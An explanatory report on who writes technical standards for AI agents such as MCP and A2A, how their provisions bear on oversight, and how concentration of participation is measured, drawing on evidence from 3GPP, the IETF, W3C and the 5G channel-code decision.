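# Who Writes the Technical Standards for AI Agents

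## What technical standards are and who writes them for AI agents

A technical standard is a published specification that many parties follow so that their products work together or meet a common requirement. Railways, USB plugs and mobile phone networks all depend on them. Since late 2024, companies have also been writing standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as calling tools or dealing with other agents. An agent that arranges a business trip has to reach a calendar, an airline and a payment service, usually run by different companies. Without a common format, developers have to build a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service.

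A protocol is a standard for the format and order of messages between systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared public adoption data for the competing specifications and found that the market had largely converged on MCP and A2A.

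The people who write a protocol decide what its messages can carry. If messages have a field for the person an agent acts for, every tool can check it and every log can include it. Otherwise, each company has to devise a substitute that other companies' software may not be able to read. Choices like this affect how well people can identify, authorise, audit, interrupt or revoke an agent.

Whether MCP counts as a standard depends on the definition. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* gives two. The narrow one, from ISO and IEC, the international bodies for general and electrical standards, covers only documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The wider one, from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, also covers rules that hold only in practice, including those from industry groups and open-source projects. MCP meets only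 the wider definition. It is a de facto standard, a specification that becomes standard because most of the market adopts it, without a formal body's approval. Mueller and Yoo's *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) gives the example of CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's computing platform, which was at one point almost indispensable for training advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes MCP as the industry standard and reports over 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits. Downloads are a loose measure of adoption because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but Edwards' comparison also suggests wide adoption.

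### Treaty bodies, formal bodies, consortia and companies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a treaty-based United Nations agency whose members are states. It has begun to develop standards specifically for AI agents, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares agent protocols with those of the internet. Each state has one vote, but members settle most technical texts by consensus, without a vote.

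ISO is not based on a treaty, but governments recognise it, which makes it a formal standards body like the ITU. Its members are national standards institutes, one for each country. SC 42, the AI committee it runs jointly with the IEC, has so far written no standards specifically about agents, though much of its work on AI applies to them. ISO also seeks consensus first and then ballots its members, with one vote per country. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

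Some formal bodies weight their members' votes. At ETSI, the European institute for telecoms standards, companies join directly, and those with a larger turnover pay higher fees and hold more votes.

A consortium is a standards organisation without government recognition. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most internet protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone may join a working group. Each group decides by rough consensus, which means that its chairs judge whether the group broadly agrees, often by asking people in the room to hum. The chairs must also make sure the group addresses objections. For agents, the more important consortium is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. AAIF has hosted MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026.

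Finally, a single company can write a specification and persuade others to use it, as Anthropic did with MCP. Many projects that begin this way leave decisions to appointed maintainers, engineers who choose which changes go in. MCP kept this arrangement when it moved to AAIF, and two lead maintainers still make the final decisions.

The AI companies came late to this work. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) found the leading AI research organisations "conspicuously absent" from standards efforts and urged them to join those under way at ISO and the engineers' association IEEE. Anthropic and Google later published their own standards for agents.

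How a company can influence a standard depends on who writes it. At the ITU it needs the support of governments, and at ETSI it helps to be large. At bodies that decide by rough consensus, such as the IETF, people who can read every draft and attend every meeting have an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues note that technology companies employ people to contribute to the IETF full time. If a project's maintainers decide what goes into the standard, it helps to employ one of them.

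### One request through both protocols

Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on her laptop to arrange a trip to New York. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls the assistant a host, meaning the application that runs the language model and manages its connections. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. The host creates a client for each outside service, and that client exchanges messages with the service's server.

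The assistant starts with her calendar. Its client sends the calendar's server a `tools/list` message, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The model picks a tool that finds free days. The client then sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the dates, the server runs the tool, and the client passes the result to the model. These steps make up the basic exchange in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

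Another company's agent books the flight, and the assistant communicates with it using A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the sequence. The assistant first fetches the booking agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. It then sends the request in a `SendMessage` call. The booking agent opens a task with its own ID, and the task moves through states such as submitted, working and completed. The assistant can see those states, but not the booking agent's model, tools or plan. The booking agent may well call MCP servers of its own to search for flights.

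Before it pays, the booking agent can change the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The assistant must then get authorisation, from the traveller if necessary. After that, the work resumes and the booking agent returns the ticket, which is an "artifact" in A2A terms.

Permission, identity and records could enter at each of these steps:

| Step | Permission | Identity | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
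| Find a tool (`tools/list`) | The server can list only the tools that the caller's credentials allow | The client can state its name and version | The server can log the request |
| Call the tool (`tools/call`) | The host can ask the user first; the server can check an access token | The token can tie the call to a user | The client can log the call and its inputs |
| Find an agent (Agent Card) | The card can state which credentials each skill needs | A signature can show which domain issued the card | The client can keep the signed card |
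| Hand over a task (`SendMessage`) | The agent can pause for approval | The agent can require the caller to authenticate | The task ID can link the messages |

Specifications use capitalised words to show how binding each provision is: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY for an option. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a human SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call, and clients SHOULD log tool use for audit. Servers MUST have proper access controls, but the protocol's own method of granting access is optional, according to its authorisation page (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a service uses that method, one server issues the access token, and Agentic AI Foundation guidance makes the MCP server responsible for validating the token and enforcing its limits.

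A2A is stricter in that it requires an authorisation check for every operation. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification leaves much to implementers. The specification does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. Messages also have no field for the operation they request, so the booking agent has to infer from free text whether the traveller wants a flight bought or only priced. AGNTCY has a reason to stress this gap because it offers an identity system meant to fill part of it, but the passages it quotes from the specification show the gap clearly enough.

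Records have a different weakness. Ghumare observes that a single request can pass through A2A to an agent that then calls MCP servers, and that each layer keeps its own trace. The traveller's assistant can log its calendar search and the booking task's ID, but the flight searches are in the booking company's logs, if it keeps any.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Nobody has to use MCP. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of such protocols to network effects, meaning that each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the rest. If 20 agents must reach 50 tools and every pair needs its own connection, developers have to write 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool implements it once, for a total of 70 implementations. Once most tools use the protocol, an agent without it can reach very little. OpenAI began to support MCP, a competitor's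 protocol, in March 2025, four months after its release. By February 2026 there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

Because of network effects, a standard with official backing can lose to one that people already use. In the 1980s, ISO and the ITU's predecessor developed a suite of network protocols called OSI, with support from the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC. Universities and research laboratories were already running a rival suite, TCP/IP, and its user base kept growing. Bucknall and colleagues report that by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

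Buyers can also require suppliers to follow a standard. Cihon lists government procurement among the main ways standards spread. In the private sector, the card industry required encrypted web connections for payments long before most other websites had them. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that such requirements will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector buy the same general-purpose models and no single buyer has much influence over the supplier.

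Law is the third route. A legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory by referring to it in a statute. A milder option, used in the EU's AI Act, is to presume that companies comply if they follow certain European standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also encourages its members to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. This route favours ISO, IEC and the ITU, which the WTO formally recognises.

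Roberts and Ziosi note that companies adopt interconnection standards with little prompting because compatibility opens markets to them. Standards that protect other people usually need a push from law, reputation or customers, and the 50 experts they interviewed reported low uptake of most international AI standards. If MCP or A2A required an oversight function, companies would adopt it along with the protocol for the sake of compatibility. Roberts and Ziosi saw comparatively little demand for interconnection standards in advanced AI, but the growth of agents has made that judgement out of date.

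### The argument in four premises

These facts suggest an argument about power over agents:

1. Participation is concentrated: a few organisations account for most of the participation or decision rights in the bodies that write agent protocols.
2. Concentration gives influence over content: those organisations get provisions into the text, or keep them out, more than others can.
3. Protocol content affects how agents can be overseen.
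4. Adopted protocols are hard to change.

If all four hold, a few organisations are now making long-lasting decisions about how far people will be able to oversee agents. That would not mean they are doing it badly. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated leadership might improve security by imposing it from the top. Mueller and Yoo defend private standard-setting for its expertise and speed, but grant that it is open to capture, in which an interest that a standards body exists to balance or constrain controls the body's decisions. Concentrated leadership alone would not be enough to show that this has happened.

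Premise 1 would be weaker if authorship, proposals and votes were spread across many unrelated organisations and no small group could block a change. A long list of supporters would not weaken it, because an organisation can support a protocol without helping to draft it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), for example, counts over 150 organisations as supporters of A2A.

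Premise 2 is harder to test. If the companies with the most participants had no more success with their proposals than anyone else, that would be evidence against it. If they had more success, that would be weaker support than it seems, because a company with many good engineers will have many good proposals. The most informative cases are those in which a dominant participant's commercial interest conflicts with the technical merits. If the dominant participant usually lost in those cases, Premise 2 would be doubtful.

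Evidence that companies provide the same oversight whatever the protocol contains would count against premise 3. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this view some support in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*. They regard MCP as a necessary layer but not a complete means of governance, and want explicit controls in the host application. A company can log its own agent's tool calls without anyone's agreement, but it cannot, on its own, verify a stranger's agent or withdraw an authority that has passed through three other companies. Premise 3 depends on functions like these, which need support on both sides of the exchange.

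There is already evidence both ways on premise 4. Two protocols have changed a great deal while in wide use. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier software relied on. Version 1.0 of A2A, which its maintainers froze in March 2026, broke every program written to read version 0.3 messages, though the official software kits include a compatibility mode.

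The internet's record is less encouraging. The IETF standardised encrypted web connections in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted ones by default in 2017. IPv6, the successor to the internet's addressing system, dates from 1998 but still serves only about half of users. MCP offers a smaller example. Its first authorisation rules relied on a method of registering clients that proved hard to implement safely. One study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found flaws in 96.6% of the servers it tested. The November 2025 specification introduced a replacement but kept the old method as a fallback. The July 2026 release deprecated the old method, but it still works.

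A handful of maintainers can publish a new version of MCP quickly, but tens of thousands of servers take longer to adopt it. If most of those servers switched promptly without a law or a dominant company forcing them to, that would count against premise 4. MCP's new policy gives at least twelve months' notice before a deprecated feature is removed, so the first removals under it will come no earlier than July 2027.

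## How to measure who takes part, and what telecom and internet data show

Checking premise 1, that participation is concentrated, requires a record of who took part and a measure of how uneven their shares were. Agent protocols have only a short record, but older standards bodies have long ones. The best documented is 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks and is a partnership of seven regional telecom bodies, including ETSI. It publishes attendance lists, meeting reports and most of the documents that companies submit.

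### What researchers can count

A proposal at 3GPP leaves a record at almost every stage. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) describes the process. A company joins one of the regional bodies and sends engineers to a working group. Before each meeting, members submit documents called contributions, and the group's elected chair decides which ones to discuss. The author presents the proposal and, if any member objects, revises the text and submits it again. When the group cannot reach consensus, the chair calls a vote, and the proposal needs 71% to pass. Approved text goes into a specification. Companies also declare standard-essential patents, which anyone who implements the standard would have to license.

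Researchers have used all of these records to measure participation, and each has gaps:

| Count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Members | Whether they do any work |
| Attendance | Whether the people in the room propose or oppose anything |
| Contributions submitted | How important they were and whether the group agreed |
| Contributions accepted | Objections that kept other text out |
| Authorship | Help from people who are not named, and how much each co-author did |
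| Chairs and editors | Whether they favour their employers |
| Votes | Everything the group settled by consensus |
| Declared patents | Whether the standard really needs them, and any text that nobody patented |

Membership is the weakest measure of activity. Qualcomm employees writing for PYMNTS (2024) put 3GPP's membership at about 550 companies in October 2023, but the official list had 848 entries because some companies had joined several times through national or regional subsidiaries. The extra entries affect voting more than engineering, since each member entity has one vote.

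Attendance is a better measure, but many people attend only to follow the work. Baron and colleagues found that 492 companies and other organisations attended 3GPP meetings between 2005 and 2014, and that 161 of them, about a third, submitted no contributions.

Opposition is the hardest thing to count. A company that persuades a working group to drop a proposal has influenced the standard as much as one that gets a proposal in, but its success appears only in the minutes, if at all. Chairs can have a similar effect by leaving a document off the agenda. In the 3GPP data, 15% of contributions never came up for discussion, usually because the meeting ran out of time.

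### Two measures of concentration

Once researchers have chosen a count, they can work out each organisation's percentage share of it. Let s₁ be the largest share, s₂ the second largest, and so on down to sₙ. The top-four share is the sum of the four largest:

CR₄ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of all the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index approaches zero when many organisations have tiny shares and reaches 10,000 when one organisation has 100%. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the index can distinguish between two standards bodies with the same top-four share. For example, the top-four share is 80% whether four companies have 20% each or one has 77% and three have 1% each, but those four companies add 1,600 to the index in the first case and 5,932 in the second.

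Suppose four organisations submit 30%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the contributions to a standard, and another 25 submit 1% each. The top-four share is 75%. The index is 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 1,650. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would produce the same index. Here that number is about six, although 29 organisations took part.

Suppose the organisations with 20% and 10% have the same state owner. Counting them as one organisation with 30% raises the index to 900 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 2,050, which is equivalent to about five equal-sized organisations. The top-four share rises only from 75% to 76%, because both organisations were already in the top four.

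### When to count several organisations as one

Some grouping of names is unavoidable. 3GPP's database lists formal change requests under 1,544 author names, which Baron and colleagues traced to 287 parent organisations. Vodafone had separate entries for Spain, Ireland and several other units. Without grouping, a large company would look like many small ones, and concentration would seem lower than it was.

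Grouping organisations by owner makes sense when the owner can decide what they propose and how they vote. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) groups companies by ultimate owner, following the usual assumption in economics that the owner determines a company's conduct. Similarly, 3GPP's rules do not allow a working group's chair and vice-chair to come from the same group of companies unless nobody else is available.

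State ownership is harder to judge, because a government may own two telecom operators and still leave their engineers to disagree about technical proposals. An instruction from the government, or a record of the operators voting together when their commercial interests differed, would be better evidence for counting them as one. Shared nationality is weaker evidence, since companies from one country often compete with each other. An analyst who cannot tell whether the owner exercises control can publish both figures, in this example 1,650 and 2,050.

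Changes of ownership can also distort comparisons over time. When Google sold Motorola Mobility to the Chinese company Lenovo, a count by the owner's nationality would have shifted Motorola's engineers from the US total to the Chinese total, even if the same people kept attending the same meetings. A merger can likewise raise the index without any change in who attends.

### Companies in mobile standards

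Baron and colleagues collected 301,316 contributions to 3GPP working groups from 2005 to 2013, when the groups were developing the 3G and 4G mobile standards. They found records for 96% of the meetings in three of 3GPP's four main divisions, and could identify the company behind 89% of the documents. Two of the three researchers worked for Qualcomm, a chip company with a large stake in mobile patents, but others can check their counts against the public records.

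Nine companies, about 2% of those that attended, submitted 60% of the contributions. This is very uneven, but it doesn't mean that any single company dominated. If the nine had equal shares, each would have had less than 7%, and the index would be a little over 400. The real figure is probably higher, because the shares were unlikely to be equal, but the published totals are not detailed enough to calculate it.

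Concentration also varied by subject. The ten most active companies submitted 47% of the contributions in the group that set service requirements, 71% in the security group, and 79% in one of the groups responsible for the core network. An average for the whole organisation would hide these differences.

New features began with a similar group of active companies. 3GPP takes up a feature only if at least four members support it and promise to work on it. The ten most frequent supporters accounted for 58% of all endorsements.

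The same companies remained prominent in 5G. Strategy Analytics' *Infrastructure Giants Lead 5G Standardization* (2020) combined several measures, including chairs and rapporteurs (who lead individual pieces of work). Its top five were Huawei of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland, Qualcomm of the United States and China Mobile, a Chinese operator. The order depended on the measure. According to an analyst's statement carried by Huawei Update, Huawei led in overall contributions, Ericsson in chairs and Nokia in the share of its papers that groups approved.

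In *Development of 5G*, Buggenhagen and Blind (2022) compared contributions to 5G standards with patents and scientific publications. A few large companies from the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, Finland and Sweden dominated both patenting and standardisation, while publishing was spread much more widely. This suggests that expertise alone does not explain who writes the standards, since many organisations that could do the research did not take part in the committees. Buggenhagen and Blind suggest that there are barriers only large companies overcome. According to PYMNTS, companies in industries that were beginning to use 5G, such as car manufacturing, also contributed relatively little.

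More recent figures show a similar pattern. MLex (2026) reported in January that a LexisNexis analysis ranked Huawei first both in patents declared to 5G and in substantive technical submissions to 3GPP. A division of LexisNexis owns MLex.

Work on 6G, the sixth generation of mobile networks, has reached its first agreed requirements, but good public counts of contributions by company are scarce. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *6G as It Is Actually Being Built*, counted contributions by topic and found that system operations and AI had attracted the most. They caution that these counts measure company interest, not agreed content. Among the 100 largest patent filers, the top five companies account for 66% of patent families, according to PatSnap's *6G Wireless Patent Landscape in 2026*. Their share of all filings would be lower.

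### Why large counts can mislead

Contribution counts reflect persistence as well as influence. At 3GPP, each revised version of a proposal counts as another document. In the data, groups sent 24% of contributions back for revision. A company that needs three attempts to win approval can therefore appear three times as active as one that succeeds on the first.

The documents also vary widely in importance. RCR Wireless' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents* notes that a change request, a proposal to alter an existing specification, can be anything from critical technical input to a spelling correction. Baron and colleagues classified 152,854 such requests from 1994 to 2012. About three quarters were corrections, including many that copied a change from an earlier release into a later one. About a fifth added a feature or changed how one worked. The broader contribution lists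 also include agendas, minutes and nominations for posts.

Co-authorship also complicates the count. The average 3GPP contribution had 1.4 authors. Giving full credit to every company named on a document favors companies that sign many joint proposals over those that work alone. Dividing the credit equally keeps the total correct but assumes that all the signatories did the same amount of work.

An acceptance rate, the proportion of a company's proposals that a group approves, corrects for some of this by separating companies that submit a lot from companies that persuade others. But the rate depends heavily on which documents are counted. Working groups approved 27% of all contributions in the 3GPP data, which Baron and colleagues take to mean that less than a third of proposals enter the standard. That understates success, because many unapproved documents were earlier versions of proposals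 that may have passed later, and others were never meant for approval. If the calculation includes only documents that groups approved or rejected, or that authors withdrew before a decision, the rate is 79%.

Acceptance rates can also inflate the apparent success of cautious companies, because routine corrections are approved more often than disputed new features. A better comparison would count only approved change requests that add or alter functions, count each once regardless of how many times it was revised, and divide credit among its authors. Even then, someone would need to read the proposals to judge which mattered.

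Patent counts are inflated for a different reason. ETSI asks its members to declare patents that may be essential, and companies often do so before the specification is final. Nobody checks each declaration, so a company can declare patents that implementers do not need. PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025) describes a steep rise in declarations and says that not all the declared patents are essential.

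The correction can be large. Managing IP's *5G SEP leadership in 2021* uses an estimate that 18.9% of Ericsson's declared 5G patent families (sets of patents on one invention in different countries) were essential. At that rate, a company with 1,000 declared families would have 189 essential ones. A competitor with 500 declared families and a rate of 50% would have 250, more than the larger portfolio. Bird & Bird's *The BMWi should not rely on the IPlytics 5G report* criticises the use of uncorrected counts to rank 5G companies for the German economics ministry.

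Citations offer another correction, since an invention that later patents cite often probably had more technical influence than one that nobody cites. Analysts have to adjust for age, because older patents have had longer to gather citations, and they may exclude a company's citations of its own patents. They can also count only inventions patented in several major markets, on the theory that companies pay for wide protection when they expect an invention to be valuable. Baron and Kanevskaia, for example, count inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan.

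Such corrections do not always change which companies rank highest. USPTO (2022), the US patent office's study of 5G, examined features associated with greater value as well as the number of filings. It named Ericsson, Huawei, LG, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung as the six most active companies. All six are also among the twenty organisations with the highest combined attendance at 3GPP and the IETF in Baron and Kanevskaia's data, so the finding that a small group leads does not depend on one measure.

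Even accurate patent counts cover only part of a standard. ABI Research's *70% of Technical Contributions and 93% of Standards Essential Patent Declarations* found that 93% of 5G declarations concerned the radio network, compared with about 70% of technical contributions. Patents are therefore a poor guide to who writes the other parts of the standard, including much of the work on security. They would be an even poorer guide for agent protocols if the companies developing them do not patent their contributions.

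### Who chairs the meetings

Leadership posts are fewer than contributions and harder to inflate. Baron and Kanevskaia compared attendees with chairs at 3GPP and the IETF, using 310,685 attendance records going back to the 1990s. They found that the five companies with the highest combined attendance, Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, had a much larger share of the chairs than of the attendees. Their figures for 2014 to 2017, which include vice-chairs, are:

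| Share | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Twenty leading organisations, including those five | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| People living in Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| People living in North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| People living in China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| People living in Japan | 8% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
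| People living in South Korea | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| People living elsewhere | 7% | 5% | 19% | 4% |

The regional figures count people by where they live, not by where their employers are headquartered. A Huawei engineer who lives in Germany counts as European. So the table cannot show how many chairs worked for Chinese companies, but it does show that people living in China held fewer chair positions than their attendance would suggest.

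Large companies may hold many chair positions because they employ experienced people. At 3GPP, the average chair had previously attended 113 meetings, compared with 57 for the average attendee. IETF chairs had written about 12 published IETF documents each, compared with two for attendees.

Baron and Kanevskaia tested this explanation by comparing newly appointed chairs with other people who had attended in the previous year. After they allowed for experience, expertise and the employer's overall involvement in standards, working for one of the five companies still improved a person's chances of becoming chair at the IETF but made no significant difference at 3GPP. This is surprising because 3GPP participants represent companies, while IETF participants formally represent only themselves. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's explicit rules for balancing interests may help.

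Companies still matter at 3GPP, because an engineer can attend 113 meetings only if someone pays for the time and travel. Companies can also hire people who already have that experience. In *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Huawei had recruited far more experienced participants than any other company. Huawei also had the most attendees at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi, the first time one company had led all three.

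### Countries at the ITU, ISO and IEC

Comparable data are harder to find for the ITU, ISO and IEC, partly because many of their documents are restricted. Published figures tend to count the posts one country holds without giving the total. They can show whether the country's position is growing but do not provide the shares needed for a top-four figure or an HHI.

China has received the most attention. Baron and Kanevskaia cite an estimate that the number of Chinese participants holding secretariats, which organise a committee's work and support its chair, rose by nearly 70% in a decade on ISO and IEC technical committees. But the number of Chinese secretariats in the two bodies fell from 88 in 2019 to 75 by the end of 2020, while the number of Chinese chairs and vice-chairs rose only from 73 to 75. The long-term growth is clear, but data from only one or two years could show a rise or a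 fall.

Chinese participants have come to hold a larger share of leadership posts at the ITU, and they have submitted many proposals. Huawei employees have chaired the multimedia study group, which covers some AI applications, as well as groups preparing work on AI standards. These posts show access to important parts of the organisation, but a list of notable chairs is weaker evidence of concentration than a count of all chairs.

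*The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) reviews participation in all three bodies and draws on interviews with 27 policy and technology experts. It finds that Chinese participants were much more active than before 2000 as attendees, authors and leaders. Western countries had previously led much of this work, so China's rise may have made participation less concentrated by country, even as China's own influence grew. Checking this would require figures for every country over the same period.

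### Authors at the IETF and participants in web standards

Researchers often measure IETF participation by person. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the 10% of contributors ranked as most influential wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) maps the connections between participants and concludes that a small core dominated.

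The IETF figure is not directly comparable with the 3GPP finding that 2% of companies submitted 60% of contributions, because it counts people rather than companies. It looks less extreme, but if many of the IETF's leading authors work for the same few employers, company shares could be much more concentrated than individual ones. Drafts are only proposals, and many never become standards.

In a newer study of participants' employers, *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues traced 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. The diversity of organisations grew at first, then stayed broadly constant or even declined. The total counts every organisation that took part at any point, so it does not show whether the mix is still broadening.

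Counting attendance at IETF meetings leaves out some active contributors, because much of the work happens on mailing lists. Affiliation data are also incomplete. Baron and Kanevskaia could identify an affiliation for 87.5% of attendance records, sometimes from the domain of an email address. The IETF's *Analysing Internet Standards* (2026), a draft on research methods, adds that identifiers can change over time and that the same organisation can appear in different forms across records.

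*Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) measured participation in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for websites and browsers. It used the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation participates equally and approaches 1 when one organisation does everything. Participation was more concentrated in W3C's chartered groups, which write its official standards, than in its other groups, with an index of 0.68 compared with 0.44. Google led by a wide margin, and apart from individual experts invited by W3C, the top four organisations were all major browser makers.

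The Gini index measures inequality, not how few organisations take part. Four companies with 25% each would score 0, even though their HHI would be 2,500. The W3C comparison is still informative because a resampling test found only a 1.1% chance of seeing such a high index in the chartered groups by accident. One plausible explanation is W3C's membership fee, which may favour large organisations and those with the strongest interest in influencing the standards.

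## How companies shaped the content of mobile and internet standards

A company can send the most engineers to a standards body and still not get the standard it wants. So testing premise 2, that concentration gives influence over content, requires cases where the record shows both what companies wanted and what happened to the standard. The best-documented cases come from mobile networks and the early internet.

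### Essential patents in GSM

The history of GSM, the second-generation mobile standard that European operators and manufacturers developed in the 1980s, shows why a company might care so much about a standard's content. Competitors can usually design around a patent, but not a standard-essential one, because a phone that departs from the standard will not connect to the network. Unless the patent's owner has promised to license it, the owner can charge for access to the whole market or refuse access.

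*Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2002) examines how essential patents shaped the GSM industry. The standard's designers tried to prevent any single patent owner from blocking their work, but the paper reports that the finished standard still contained many essential patents.

Motorola, an American manufacturer, had one of the strongest patent portfolios. It preferred to exchange licences with a few other patent owners instead of selling them to everyone. In a cross-licence, each company lets the other use its patents, often with little money changing hands. Suppose five manufacturers own essential patents and each asks for 3% of the price of a phone. If the five cross-license, they owe each other nothing, but a newcomer with no patents owes 15%. If any of the five refuses to license its patents to the newcomer,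 the newcomer cannot legally sell phones. The manufacturers with patents to trade, such as Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens, became the leading GSM suppliers.

These companies might have led anyway, because they had supplied telephone operators for decades and had helped to develop the technology. The case is also better evidence of what companies gain from influencing a standard than of how they come to influence it. Motorola's patents became powerful because the standard used the company's inventions, but the engineers may have chosen those inventions on merit.

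ETSI later adopted a patent policy in response to the problems with GSM. Such policies ask participants to license their essential patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Companies can't refuse outright to license these patents, but they can negotiate the price, so they still gain by getting their inventions into the standard. *The limits to IPR standardization policies as evidenced by strategic patenting* examines how companies did this under the new policy in UMTS, the third-generation mobile standard.

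### The choice of codes for 5G

In 2016, 3GPP had to choose the channel codes for 5G. A channel code adds extra bits to a radio message so that the receiver can correct errors. For example, the 5G broadcast channel, which carries basic information about the network, uses 864 transmitted bits to protect 32 bits of information and 24 check bits, according to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024).

4G had used turbo codes for data, and two other types of code were candidates to replace them. A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code links the bits through many checks. Each check covers only a few bits, so a decoder can run many of them at once, which makes it fast. A polar code combines the bits so that some positions become very reliable and others almost useless. The sender puts the information in the reliable positions and fixed values in the rest. The decoder works through the positions largely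 in order, which makes it harder to speed up, but the code performs well on short messages.

The group needed one decision for data channels, which carry users' traffic in long blocks, and another for control channels, which carry short instructions between the phone and the network. At a meeting in August, companies lined up as follows for mobile broadband:

| Proposal | Backers included | Result in the 5G standard |
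|---|---|---|
| LDPC for data | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel, ZTE | Adopted |
| Turbo codes for data, at least at lower speeds | Ericsson, LG, NEC, Orange | Rejected |
| Polar codes for data | Huawei, China Mobile, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom | Rejected |
| Polar codes for control | Huawei, China Mobile, Vodafone, MediaTek | Adopted, except for the shortest messages |
| 4G's convolutional code for control | Ericsson, Nokia, LG, Orange | Rejected |

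Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes. On 8 October, two days before the next meeting opened in Lisbon, Huawei (2016) announced that a field trial had reached 27 gigabits per second. The company said polar codes could serve all three planned uses of 5G: fast broadband, highly reliable links and large numbers of small devices.

The plan was to choose the data code in Lisbon and agree on the technical observations behind the choice, according to the chair's notes quoted in 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). By then, eight companies that had signed the LDPC proposal in August, including ZTE, Xiaomi and InterDigital, had signed one for polar codes. Ericsson, Orange, LG, Sony and others still wanted turbo codes alongside LDPC. Their submission, 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, which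 no commercial product yet used.

At the Lisbon meeting, the group chose LDPC for long data blocks and postponed the decision on short ones. In Reno in November, it chose LDPC for all broadband data and polar codes for the control channels. Signals Research's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), written by analysts who were there, calls the result "an agreement of sorts".

The split makes engineering sense. *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025) explains that LDPC suits the data channels because it offers high throughput, low latency and simple decoding. Polar codes work best on the short messages that control channels carry. A panel with no commercial interests might have made the same choice. But performance alone did not determine the choice, because the group had already agreed that all the candidates performed comparably on large blocks. The companies disagreed about the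 cost and risk of building each decoder.

The split also benefited both winning camps. Every 5G phone has to handle both data and control messages, so patents on either code can be essential to every phone. Manufacturers bear the cost of building two kinds of decoder.

No single company dictated this result. Huawei, which later led 5G in overall contributions, failed to get its preferred code adopted for the data channels. Ericsson held the most committee chairs, but its preferred code lost both contests. Each code that was adopted, however, had the backing of several of the largest participants. Polar codes would probably not have got so far without a large company to pay for the trials and simulations.

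3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) records that the 6G study still uses LDPC and polar codes as its baseline.

### Commercial stakes at the IETF

Companies cannot join the IETF as members, so their influence there is harder to observe. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010; journal version 2012) measured how much longer working groups take to agree when more money is at stake, a side effect of rivalry between companies.

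The share of IETF participants who worked in the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Conflicts between companies followed. One group received competing proposals for instant messaging from Microsoft and AOL, and in another, Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless access points.

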